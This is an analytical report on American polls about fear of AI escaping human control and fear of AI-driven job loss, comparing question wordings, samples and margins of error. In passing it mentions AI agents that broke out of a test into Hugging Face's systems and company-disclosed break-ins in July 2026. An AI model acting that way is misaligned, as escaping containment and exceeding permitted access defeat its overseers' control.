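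The answers were words rather than numbers, so another respondent could have chosen the same one while thinking of a one-in-a-thousand chance. Middle options also attract people who have no firm view and want to give a sensible-sounding answer. "Moderate" was the most common of the three answers among both Trump and Harris voters, which could mean that many people were unsure or that many saw a moderate risk.

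The word "could" doesn't specify how large the risk must be either. Someone who sees a very small risk still thinks AI could destroy humanity, so counting everyone who thinks it possible would give a figure above 63%, while counting only those who think it likely would give a lower one. The 63% is accurate as the share who see at least a moderate risk, and Politico's sentence is defensible.

The headlines saying that Americans "fear" this outcome or are "terrified" of it are harder to defend, because Public First asked about the size of a risk, and people can call a risk significant without being afraid. Landymore also writes that the public largely believes what AI leaders say, since only 26% saw their warnings as a marketing stunt. But the other 74% presumably includes people who had no opinion and people who think the warnings are sincere but wrong.

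Polls with stronger wording get figures closer to 37% than to 63%. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Differences in sample and timing could explain some of the variation, but roughly a quarter to somewhat over a third of Americans seem to regard extinction from AI as a serious prospect rather than a mere possibility.

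The 17% figure for "almost certainly" warrants more caution, because bogus answers can inflate small, extreme shares like this one. Reporters also disagree about what these respondents believe. The Blaze reports that they think AI *will* almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore reports that they are almost certain it *could*, which is a far weaker belief.

Harris voters were 9 or 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see a risk, whether or not "moderate" answers are counted. Landymore reports that 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In The Blaze's figures, 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters saw a significant risk or near-certainty. But the same share of each group, 17%, chose "almost certainly".

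### Control over machines or over one's own life

Respondents may also take a question about "control" to be about whether they themselves have it. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a version of this argument. It begins with racing drivers who complain that AI now helps decide how their engines deploy power, then turns to workers and business owners who want to stay "in the driver's seat".

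Much of the evidence in the essay is about personal or commercial control. In focus groups, young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. Among business owners and senior executives, 86% agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. A company could want that kind of control even over software that always does what it is told, so the 86% figure is almost no evidence of fear of rogue AI.

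The essay shows that Americans care about personal control, but not that they have it in mind when a pollster asks about AI escaping human control. The same pollster asked voters whether they worried more about economic disruption or about AI "falling out of human control", and they leaned towards economic disruption. If most of them had taken "control" to mean control over their own work, the two options would have meant much the same thing, and it is not obvious why either would have come out ahead.

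The October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll is a better test of whether people distinguish losing personal control from extinction, because it covered the two risks in separate questions. In that poll, 62% saw a high risk to people's decision-making and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, so at least 29% of adults must have distinguished the two, rating the first risk high and the second lower.

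Party differences were modest on the decision-making question. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (63%) and Republicans (55%) saw a high risk, as did 67% of adults under 50, according to The Pulse of NH. The question described a gradual loss of skill, like the one people already associate with satellite navigation, so respondents could agree without imagining AI that resists people. The 62% figure therefore doesn't show that Americans expect machines to take over.

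When a question mentions "human control" without explaining it, people can confuse different meanings of the term. The Los Angeles Times interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, about the October poll. His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He seems to have meant his own powerlessness rather than a failure of the software.

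One interview can't show how common this is, but it suggests that people agree for several different reasons when asked the broadest questions, such as whether AI should stay under human control. Questions about models acting "on their own" are less prone to this problem. Bryson Gillette's question is too, because it refers to "humans" and a specific technology, although a few respondents may still have been thinking about how little say they themselves would have.

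### Whether fear rose after July 2026

The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in late July 2026 may well have made people more afraid. To test this, a pollster would need to have asked about the same fear in the same words shortly before and after the disclosures.

The closest match to a question about losing control is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). By 20 November that year, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults in a second poll (YouGov, 2023). In a survey from late November and early December 2024, it was 36% of 1,110 adults, as reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The 10-point fall since April 2023 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

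(The 2024 survey has an odd detail. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned about extinction. Since self-described experts were also overrepresented among supporters of superhuman AI in 2025, perhaps confidence in one's own knowledge goes with strong views in both directions.)

Concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42%, and 44% of conservatives, compared with 45%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their increase alone would add about 5 points to the share of all adults who are concerned.

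That is good evidence that concern among liberals has risen since 2023, but weak evidence about July 2026, because the rise could have happened at any point in between. Some of it may well have come before July. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. Party isn't the same as ideology, and the question wasn't specifically about AI, but a political gap of this kind already existed in the spring.

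The break-ins also don't explain why only liberals changed their views, since conservatives could read the same news. People may have started to take cues from politicians, with President Trump backing fast development and Senator Sanders calling for a ban on superintelligence. Liberals and conservatives may also have seen different coverage.

Quinnipiac's polls fit the dates better but measure views of AI's effect on daily life, not fear of losing control. In March 2026, 55% of adults said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, 53% said so, a difference within the margins of error. Someone could become much more afraid of rogue AI over the summer and still find AI useful for writing emails, so the flat result doesn't rule out a rise in fear of losing control.

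In response to Gallup's annual question about AI's effect on society, 40% of adults said AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The rise from 2025 to 2026 returned opinion to about where it had been in 2023, so comparing only the last two years would exaggerate how much alarm has grown.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may provide the most useful baseline. It reports two waves of a probability-panel survey with the same core questions. The second wave, of 1,320 adults, ran from 16 June to 19 July 2026, ending just before the disclosures. Another wave with the same questions would show much more clearly what changed afterwards. Until there is one, it is plausible but unproven that the July break-ins made Americans more afraid of losing control of AI.

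## Fear of losing jobs to AI

Americans are far more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country than to fear for their own. Poll questions on the subject measure at least four different beliefs:

- AI will reduce the number of jobs overall
- AI will make entry-level work harder to find
- AI could put someone in my household out of work
- AI could take my own job

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* covers the first three in one survey of 6,594 people, dated 11 March 2026. The firm uses online panels and tests political messages for their effect on support for Democrats. The main figure on households comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 8 June, in which 53% feared AI could put them or someone they live with out of work (Reuters, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026).

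| Belief | Subject of the question | Poll | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs overall | US jobs over the next 10 years | Gallup | Adults | 79% expect fewer |
| Fewer jobs overall | US jobs over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults | 71% expect fewer |
| Fewer jobs overall | Job opportunities for people | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397 adults | 70% expect fewer |
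| Fewer jobs overall | Jobs available in the US | CBS News | 2,064 adults | 65% expect fewer |
| Entry-level work | Young people finding fewer openings because of AI | Blue Rose Research | 6,594 people | 79% concerned |
| My household | Respondent or a family member losing a job to AI in the next year | Blue Rose Research | 6,594 people | 56% concerned |
| My household | AI putting the respondent or a household member out of work | Reuters/Ipsos | 4,531 adults | 53% worried |
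| My own job | Losing a job or working hours to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Employed adults | 41% worried |
| My own job | AI making the respondent's job obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll | 800 employed adults | 30% concerned |

More respondents worry about AI's effect on jobs in the country (65% to 79%) than about their own job (30% to 41%). The own-job figures cover only people with jobs, so they would be lower as shares of all adults. About 19% of all adults in the Quinnipiac survey and 29% in the Annenberg survey were employed and worried about their job.

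The drop may be partly due to the switch from expectation in the first four rows to worry in the others. Blue Rose Research avoided this switch by asking "how concerned are you" throughout. It found that 77% were concerned about AI eliminating entire industries faster than new ones can be created, 21 points more than were concerned about their own family. However, only the family question was limited to the next year, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable.

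### Fewer jobs overall

Pew asked people whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years, and 14% chose "not sure". *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

Other pollsters also found a rise. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (September 2026) reports an increase from 73% to 79% in a year. The figure was 75% before it fell to 73%, so the longer-term rise is only 4 points.

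The time frame may explain some of the differences between the polls. Leaving out people who were unsure or didn't answer, 83% of Pew's respondents expected fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 74% in the Quinnipiac poll, which set no time limit. Gallup's figure, for 10 years, was 79%. Many people probably take a question with no time limit to be about the near future, and they may be readier to predict job losses by the 2040s than losses soon.

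The CBS News poll, which YouGov conducted from 13 to 15 May 2026, is the outlier. It found that 18% thought AI would increase the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026), compared with 5% in Pew's poll and 7% in Quinnipiac's. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so bogus answers might explain part of the difference.

Annenberg's figure is lower again, at 58%, but its question was slightly different. In June and July 2026, it asked whether AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over the next 10 years would be positive, negative or equally both, and 58% said negative. Another 23% said equally both, and some of them may expect a net loss of jobs along with better work for those who remain. In Ipsos (2026), conducted in June, 67% took the view that AI will make workers' experience worse "by eliminating jobs" and by putting them under more pressure to be productive. People who expected only the extra pressure had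 no separate answer to choose, so the 67% can't tell us how many people expect job losses.

People can expect job losses and still think AI will make the country richer. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults by Axios and the polling firm CivicScience. Positive answers led by 10 points when respondents were asked whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points when they were asked whether it would create more jobs.

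Berkowitz interprets this as a gap between the collective and individual effects people expect from AI. But the number of jobs in the country is also a collective outcome. The survey shows that people expect the gains from AI not to extend to employment, but not what they expect to happen to their own work.

### Young workers and the missing government plan

Pollsters have asked less about entry-level work than about jobs in general. In the Blue Rose survey, 79% of respondents were concerned that young people entering the workforce would find fewer openings because of AI, and 17% were not.

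That figure is almost the same as the 77% who were concerned about entire industries, and identical to the 79% who were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, so many respondents may have been expressing one general worry about AI and work each time. The survey shows that people sympathise with young job-seekers, but it is poor evidence that they think entry-level jobs are more at risk than others. A pollster would have to ask which workers AI threatens most.

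The question about a government plan also combines worry about job losses with distrust of the government. A person who thinks large losses are unlikely could still worry that nobody has prepared for them. In its summary, Blue Rose describes the 79% as worried about having no plan for "the displacement of entire industries in a tinderbox economy", though respondents had judged a plainer statement about protecting workers. Blue Rose also claims that anxiety "has shifted from a personal concern to a societal crisis", but gives no earlier figures to show a shift.

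*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls the deck a Democratic messaging document and objects to questions that made people choose between helping workers and enriching technology companies. That objection is fair for those questions, but the job-concern items were simple ratings. ITIF also argues that loaded language about a "rigged" economy primed respondents. Blue Rose asked its question about rigging in a separate survey in December 2025, so that question at least can't have influenced the March answers. The better criticism of the job items is that they all named harms and no benefits.

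Some young adults believe job losses to AI have already begun. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27% of people aged 18 to 34 thought an employer had replaced them or someone they know with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the true share of job losses is smaller, but both figures could be right because the poll also counted people the respondents know. Suppose 1% of people had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew 30 people well enough to have heard about it. The chance that the respondent or at least one of those 30 people had lost a job this way would be 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%.

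Respondents may also be wrong about why they lost work. Reuters interviewed Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey who had recently lost work writing letters to government officials. She suspected that AI had played a part, but people in her position often can't confirm that.

### The household, and a puzzle about causes

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 37% were not worried about AI putting someone in their household out of work, and 10% were unsure or didn't answer. More people should report this worry about their household than about their own job, because a retired woman can worry about her husband's job and a student about a parent's.

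Blue Rose Research's 56% is similar, although its question was about family, which is usually a wider group, and covered only the next year. The firm also found that 52% were concerned about themselves or someone in their family losing a job in the next year, with no cause mentioned. This is odd, because anyone concerned about job loss to AI has a reason to be concerned about job loss in general, so the general question should have produced at least as high a figure.

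The same people may not have answered both questions. Blue Rose gives a single sample size, 6,594, for the whole survey and doesn't say whether each person was asked every question.

If every respondent answered both questions, at least 4% were concerned about job loss caused by AI but not about job loss in general. The share could be much higher, because any respondents concerned only about job loss in general would partly offset this group in the totals.

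If Blue Rose instead showed each question to a random half of the sample, the gap could in principle be due to chance. With 3,297 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/3,297 + 0.52 × 0.48/3,297) = 0.024

or ±2.4 points. Weighting might raise that to about 3 points, which is still less than the gap of 4, though for online panels these margins are only a rough guide. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation in either case, and mentioning AI probably did raise the number of people who said they were concerned.

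One possible reason is that a specific cause makes an event easier to imagine. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called the conjunction fallacy, in which people sometimes rate a detailed event as more likely than a broader one that includes it. People may also have used the question to express their opinion of AI. A nurse who feels secure in her job but dislikes AI might say she is concerned, because "not concerned" sounds like approval.

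Respondents could also have answered both questions without making a mistake, if they assumed that the general one was about losing a job for reasons other than AI. The survey had already asked about AI separately. This explanation only works if the same people saw both questions, so it would help to know how Blue Rose assigned them.

A majority was concerned about a job loss in the family without any mention of AI, and mentioning it added only 4 points, so it would be wrong to treat the 56% as fear that AI has created, whichever explanation is right. Many of the people worried about AI are presumably worried about work anyway, because of layoffs or a weak employer, and AI is one more reason. The Reuters/Ipsos figure may have the same problem. Finding out how much of the 53% is specifically about AI would require asking a similar group about losing work for any reason.

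### One's own job

Quinnipiac found that 10% of employed adults were very concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, 20% were somewhat concerned, and 48% were not concerned at all. Yet 70% of all respondents expected fewer jobs. Retired and unemployed people don't explain the gap, since 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer job opportunities. With 69% of employed people not especially concerned about their own jobs, at least about 40% must have expected fewer opportunities but not been especially concerned for themselves.

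People can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and think their own job is safe. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the people who thought their own job was safe. Many workers also expect to retire or change careers before AI could replace them. Others may be too optimistic. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

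Annenberg's figure of 41% comes from almost the same period, February and March 2026, but is 11 points higher than Quinnipiac's, which is too large a difference to be chance. Annenberg's question covered having one's hours reduced as well as losing the job. Quinnipiac's word "obsolete" is also narrow, because a company might lay off a worker to free up money for AI while still needing the work done. The method may have mattered too. Quinnipiac used live interviewers, while most of Annenberg's respondents answered online, where it is perhaps easier to admit to being afraid.

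Gallup's annual question is broader because it covers any technology. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 21% to 30% between April 2025 and March 2026. So fear for one's own job is growing along with pessimism about jobs in general, though it started from a much lower level.

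Fewer people expect to lose their own jobs soon. In a separate Gallup survey from February 2026, 18% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025, according to LatestLY (2026).

People can also expect AI to hurt them even if they keep their current jobs, and questions about losing those jobs don't measure this worry. Blue Rose found that 72% were concerned about AI driving down wages "for people like you", which is much closer to its figures for the country than to its figure for job loss in the family. In a survey of workers published in February 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 32% thought AI would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run.

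### Who worries

Young adults have become much more pessimistic about jobs in general. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 65 and over rose from 58% to 63%. Gallup found an increase from 62% to 75% among under-30s in one year.

Polls differ on whether young people are now the most pessimistic. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Gen Z (born from 1997 to 2008) was the most pessimistic group, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities. Pew found almost no difference between under-30s and people aged 30 to 64, and in Gallup's poll people aged 45 to 59 were more pessimistic than younger people, at 84%. CBS News reported that younger people were less likely to expect job losses, and suggested this was because they were more familiar with AI.

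The explanation from CBS News doesn't fit Quinnipiac's results, where Gen Z claimed to know the most about AI and was also the most pessimistic. Sampling may better explain the disagreement. YouGov's figure for young adults comes from an opt-in sample and deserves less weight here than Pew's or Quinnipiac's.

Being gloomy about the job market doesn't seem to make young people especially afraid for their own jobs. Quinnipiac's figures by generation show this well:

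| Generation | Expect fewer job opportunities | Concerned about own job (employed only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 81% | 26% |
| Millennials | 71% | 34% |
| Gen X | 67% | 25% |
| Baby boomers | 66% | 35% |

Few employed people were surveyed in each generation, so differences of less than about 10 points in the last column could easily be chance. But Annenberg's larger sample has a similar pattern. Among people who were working, about 33% of those under 30 were worried about losing their job or hours, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49. A likely reason is that young people who don't have a career yet have less to lose and worry mainly about finding a good job.

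S&P Global (2026) instead found that age was the main influence on people's fears. In its survey of internet users, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 24 strongly agreed that AI could "someday" eliminate their jobs, compared with below 16% across all ages. The word "someday" may explain the gap, because a 20-year-old has about 45 years of work ahead and a 60-year-old has only a few.

Education makes little difference to fear of losing one's job. Quinnipiac found that 30% of employed people with a four-year degree were concerned, as were 30% of those without one. Reuters/Ipsos also found fairly similar levels of worry across education groups. College-educated workers used to be much less worried than others about technology replacing them, but Gallup reported in 2023 that they had become as worried as everyone else.

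Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) found that nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them with their work and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. The type of work may matter more than the degree. In the Quinnipiac poll, 32% of white-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers.

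Women were also more worried than men about their own jobs in that poll, by 39% to 23%, whereas Reuters/Ipsos, which asked about households, found little difference between the sexes. Both results could be right, because men and women who live together are answering about the same household, which will tend to hide differences between them.

Democrats are more worried than Republicans in most of the surveys. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were worried about jobs overall. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried about jobs in their household. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 50% of employed Democrats, 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans were worried about their own jobs.

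Quinnipiac found no such gap on people's own jobs, with 24% of employed Democrats and 26% of employed Republicans concerned. Independents were the most worried, at 34%. Annenberg counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, so if Quinnipiac's worried independents mostly lean Democratic, the two polls' results would be closer than they look. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Democrats seem more pessimistic about jobs in general, but it is unclear whether they feel more at risk themselves.

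Evidence also conflicts on whether using AI makes people more afraid of it. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis, 2026) found that workers who use AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who use it a few times a month or year. Good management practices seemed to prevent the extra anxiety. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues conclude in a working paper that workers learn by using AI what it can replace, and form beliefs about losing their jobs well before any losses happen.

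In Annenberg's survey, however, heavy users of AI were hardly more worried than anyone else. Among people with jobs, about 42% of heavy users were worried, compared with 39% of light users and 46% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month. Annenberg counted any use, including at home, and asking a chatbot for recipes teaches people little about whether it could do their job. Frequent use at work is also most common in jobs where AI is most useful, so Makridis's frequent users may be more afraid partly because their jobs are more exposed to AI.

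## Which worries Americans more, control or jobs

More Americans worry about losing jobs to AI than about losing control of it, judging by the surveys that asked the same people about both. Worry about job loss is about as common as worry about milder kinds of lost control, such as people no longer being able to make decisions without AI, but it is more than 30 points more common than worry about rogue AI or human extinction.

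Separate polls can't settle which worry is greater, because the answer depends on which two are compared. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and Reuters/Ipsos found 53% worried about AI putting someone in their household out of work, which would put concern about human survival 20 points ahead. But Gallup found 79% expecting fewer jobs, and the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found 33% who saw a high risk of extinction, which would put jobs 46 points ahead.

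The four figures measure different kinds of answer. The 73% counts people who were "somewhat concerned", while the 33% counts only those who saw a high risk. The 79% were making a prediction. The 53% were answering a question about their own households, which tends to draw less concern than a question about society or humanity. *Study Report*, by Travis M., reports that 43% of 403 people surveyed by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

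When one pollster asks the same people about both fears, the date, sample and recruitment method are identical, and someone who clicks "worried" every time adds to both totals. In most of the surveys below, though, the wording and answer options differ between the two questions.

### Rating, picking and choosing

A pollster can ask people to rate each worry separately, pick their few biggest worries from a list, or choose between two. In an invented example of how much the format matters, a pollster asks the same 100 people about job loss, loss of control, fraud, fake news and privacy in all three formats. Ratings run from 1 (not worried) to 5 (extremely worried).

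| Group | Rating of job loss | Rating of loss of control | Three biggest worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people | 5 | 4 | Jobs, fraud, fake news |
| 25 people | 4 | 5 | Control, jobs, fraud |
| 20 people | 2 | 2 | Fraud, fake news, privacy |

If the pollster counts a 4 or a 5 as "worried", and if the 20 people with no preference split evenly when they have to choose, the results are:

| Format | Jobs | Control |
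|---|---|---|
| Rating each worry | 80 | 80 |
| Choosing between the two | 65 | 35 |
| Picking the top three | 80 | 25 |

Nobody's opinion changes from one row to the next, yet the lead for jobs is 0, 30 or 55 points.

The ratings tie because the pollster merged the 4s with the 5s. They would still tie if the first two groups swapped sizes and most people worried more about control. So you can't tell from a tie in a real poll which fear is stronger.

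Making people choose between the two worries shows which one ranks higher, but not how close they are. Someone who rates them 5 and 4 counts the same as someone who rates them 5 and 1. The 20 people who aren't worried about either also add 10 to each side, so the 65 who choose jobs include 10 who hardly worry about jobs.

Which three worries people pick depends on what else is on the list. If the pollster removed fraud and the 55 people who had picked it chose control instead, the number choosing control would rise from 25 to 80, even though no one had become more worried.

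### Surveys that asked about both

At least five surveys asked the same people about both fears, or something close to them, and all five had respondents judge each item separately. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025. The AI company Anthropic (2026) describes the first wave of its Public Record, a very large survey that YouGov ran from its opt-in panel. The Associated Press and NORC ran a poll in late September 2026. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) gives its field dates. The other two are the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll and the Clearer Thinking study.

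| Survey | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Jobs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | 13–18 August 2025, 4,446 adults | Concern about jobs, and whether a statement about control is true | 71% concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently" | 67% say AI will have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately can't control |
| Clearer Thinking | October 2025, 403 people | Concern, from 0 to 4, about each of 16 items | Elimination of jobs came 4th | Ceding control to AIs came 7th, superintelligence 13th |
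| Anthropic/YouGov | 1 November–11 December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Worry about each of 20 harms | 64% worried about job loss | 27% worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Importance as a government priority | About 8 in 10 call protecting workers highly important | About 8 in 10 call keeping AI under human control highly important |
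| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | Level of risk | 65% see a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs | 62% see a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI, 33% of human extinction |

Bryson Gillette's September 2026 poll doesn't show whether Americans worry more about losing control of AI or losing jobs. Mousicos writes that voters fear losing control of powerful AI and that workers still fear for their jobs. But the poll's 61% figure on control measures what respondents expect to happen rather than how worried they are, so it can't be ranked against fear of job loss.

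#### Reuters/Ipsos: a lead that depends on the undecided

The 4-point lead for jobs in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is weaker than it looks, because Ipsos apparently made it easier to stay undecided about control than about jobs. HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows* reports that 71% were concerned about jobs and 28% were not, leaving 1% who took neither side. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 67% thought AI would have uncontrollable consequences and 14% did not, leaving 19% who took neither side.

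Leaving out undecided people reverses the order. Among those who took a side, about 83% expected uncontrollable consequences (67 out of 81) and about 72% were concerned about jobs (71 out of 99). This may overstate the fear of losing control, since undecided people might mostly have said no if pressed. But even if the 19% who were undecided about control had split 15 points to 4 in favor of no, the two fears would have tied at 71% of all respondents.

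Other features of the control question push its result up. People tend to agree with statements, and this one was about "consequences", which could mean almost anything. Someone who thinks AI will cause mass unemployment that no government can stop could agree with it, and the same fear would then appear in both the control and jobs results. GovTech reports that 67% are "afraid" of uncontrollable consequences, but Ipsos reports only that they expect them.

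The job question was unusually narrow because it specified people out of work *permanently*. A worker who expects a rough decade followed by new kinds of jobs could answer "not concerned". The two questions differ in many ways, some likely to raise concern about control and others concern about jobs, so it seems best to treat this poll as a tie.

#### AP-NORC: a tie near the ceiling

The AP-NORC poll produced a different kind of tie. If 80% of adults called each goal highly important, at least 60% must have said so of both. Because people could rate both goals highly important, their answers can't show which one they would give up first.

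About half of respondents called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Respondents therefore weren't just approving of everything on the list, and protecting workers and keeping control of AI stand out as things they want from the government. These ratings don't measure how worried people are about either one.

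#### Anthropic: a 37-point lead

Anthropic's survey has the largest gap between the two worries. YouGov showed respondents 20 possible harms, asked them to flag each one that concerned them personally, and then asked how worried they were about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Job loss came first at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

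The 37-point gap is too large to be sampling error in a survey of nearly 52,000 people. Job loss was the top fear in every state, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%).

The heaviest users of AI put the fears in the same order too. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss and 46% about dependency. Among non-users the figures were 70% and 62%. Both fears were 16 points lower among daily users, and job loss led by 8 points in each group. (Makridis found that frequent users at work were *more* likely to fear losing their jobs, but he asked people about their own jobs within five years.)

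The figure of about a quarter probably understates how many Americans worry about AI escaping human control. The item described a rogue AI that destroys civilisation, so someone who worried only about smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking into a bank's computers, had no particular reason to select it. People also tend to mark only their main worries on a long checklist. Only three of the 20 harms worried a majority, whereas CBS News and YouGov, asking about fewer things in September 2026, found that most adults worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. The nine months between the surveys may explain part of that difference, but the wording and the long list probably explain much of it.

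Anthropic warns that its figures for hopes and fears aren't comparable. Respondents could flag as many fears as they liked, but they picked only their top three hopes from a list of 17. So although 64% flagged job loss and 48% chose curing disease, this doesn't show that Americans fear unemployment more than they hope for cures.

#### ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos: three possible winners

The October poll is the most useful of the five for this question because respondents rated one risk involving jobs and several resembling loss of control on the same scale in the same interview. Judging by iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, the published "high risk" figures combine the answers "high" and "very high", so they don't separate strong alarm from ordinary concern.

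Jobs led losing the ability to decide without AI by 65% to 62%. The margin of error on a lead like this needs a different formula from the one for two separate polls, because the same people gave both answers. If b is the share who rated only the first risk high, c the share who rated only the second high, and n the number of respondents, the margin is

1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

The published percentages give b − c, which is 0.03, but not b and c themselves. Suppose half of all respondents rated both risks high. Then b is 0.15 and c is 0.12, and the margin is

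1.96 × √((0.27 − 0.0009)/2,545) = 0.020

or ±2.0 points. If the overlap were as small as it could possibly be (27% of respondents), the margin would be ±3.3 points. So the lead may or may not be due to chance, and after weighting it is less certain still. Either way it is too small to matter much.

At least 32% of adults must have seen a high risk to jobs but not a high risk of extinction. Across the political spectrum, more people saw a high risk to jobs than a high risk of extinction. ABC News reports that majorities of every party saw a high risk to jobs, while 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

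Yet the most common worry, at 73%, was AI hacking secure computer systems, which arguably counts as loss of control. A few months earlier, AI agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and a respondent who remembered that could well have pictured an AI acting on its own. Another would have pictured a criminal using AI to steal passwords, which is misuse, and the poll can't distinguish the two. Worry about control among the same 2,545 people was therefore 8 points ahead of worry about jobs, 3 points behind or 32 points behind, depending on which item is used to measure it.

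#### The one direct choice

None of the five surveys made respondents choose between the two fears. The pollster who wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation gave voters a similar choice, and they leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control. That supports the lead for jobs, although "economic disruption" also covers things like inflation and a stock-market crash. In September, Quinnipiac made respondents choose between human misuse and autonomous agents, with no option about work.

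### How far the fears come apart

Clearer Thinking's study is small and its participants were volunteers from a recruitment platform, so it's a poor guide to national percentages. It is useful because it examined how the fears relate to one another. Participants saw the 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated how much each worried them from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely").

Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control, with job elimination fourth. The two items related to losing control ranked lower. Society gradually handing over decisions to AIs was seventh, and superintelligence was 13th. The study described superintelligence as an AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, potentially in harmful ways.

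The concerns in fourth and 13th place had similar scores. A shorter account of the study, *What’s scaring people about AI?*, reports that the 12 concerns below the top three "all clustered closely together". Only AI suffering, in last place, scored clearly below the rest.

Travis M. cautions against reading much into the order of items whose 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially. That is sensible, but stricter than necessary when the same people rated both items. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, which would be ordinary for a five-point scale, each average would have a margin of about ±0.12 points, and the intervals would overlap until two averages were 0.24 apart. But the average correlation between concerns was 0.48, and with that correlation a difference of about 0.12 would be statistically significant. Job elimination could therefore be slightly ahead of ceding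 control even though the two look tied. Another hint of this is that job elimination was the only item outside the top three whose interval overlapped any of theirs.

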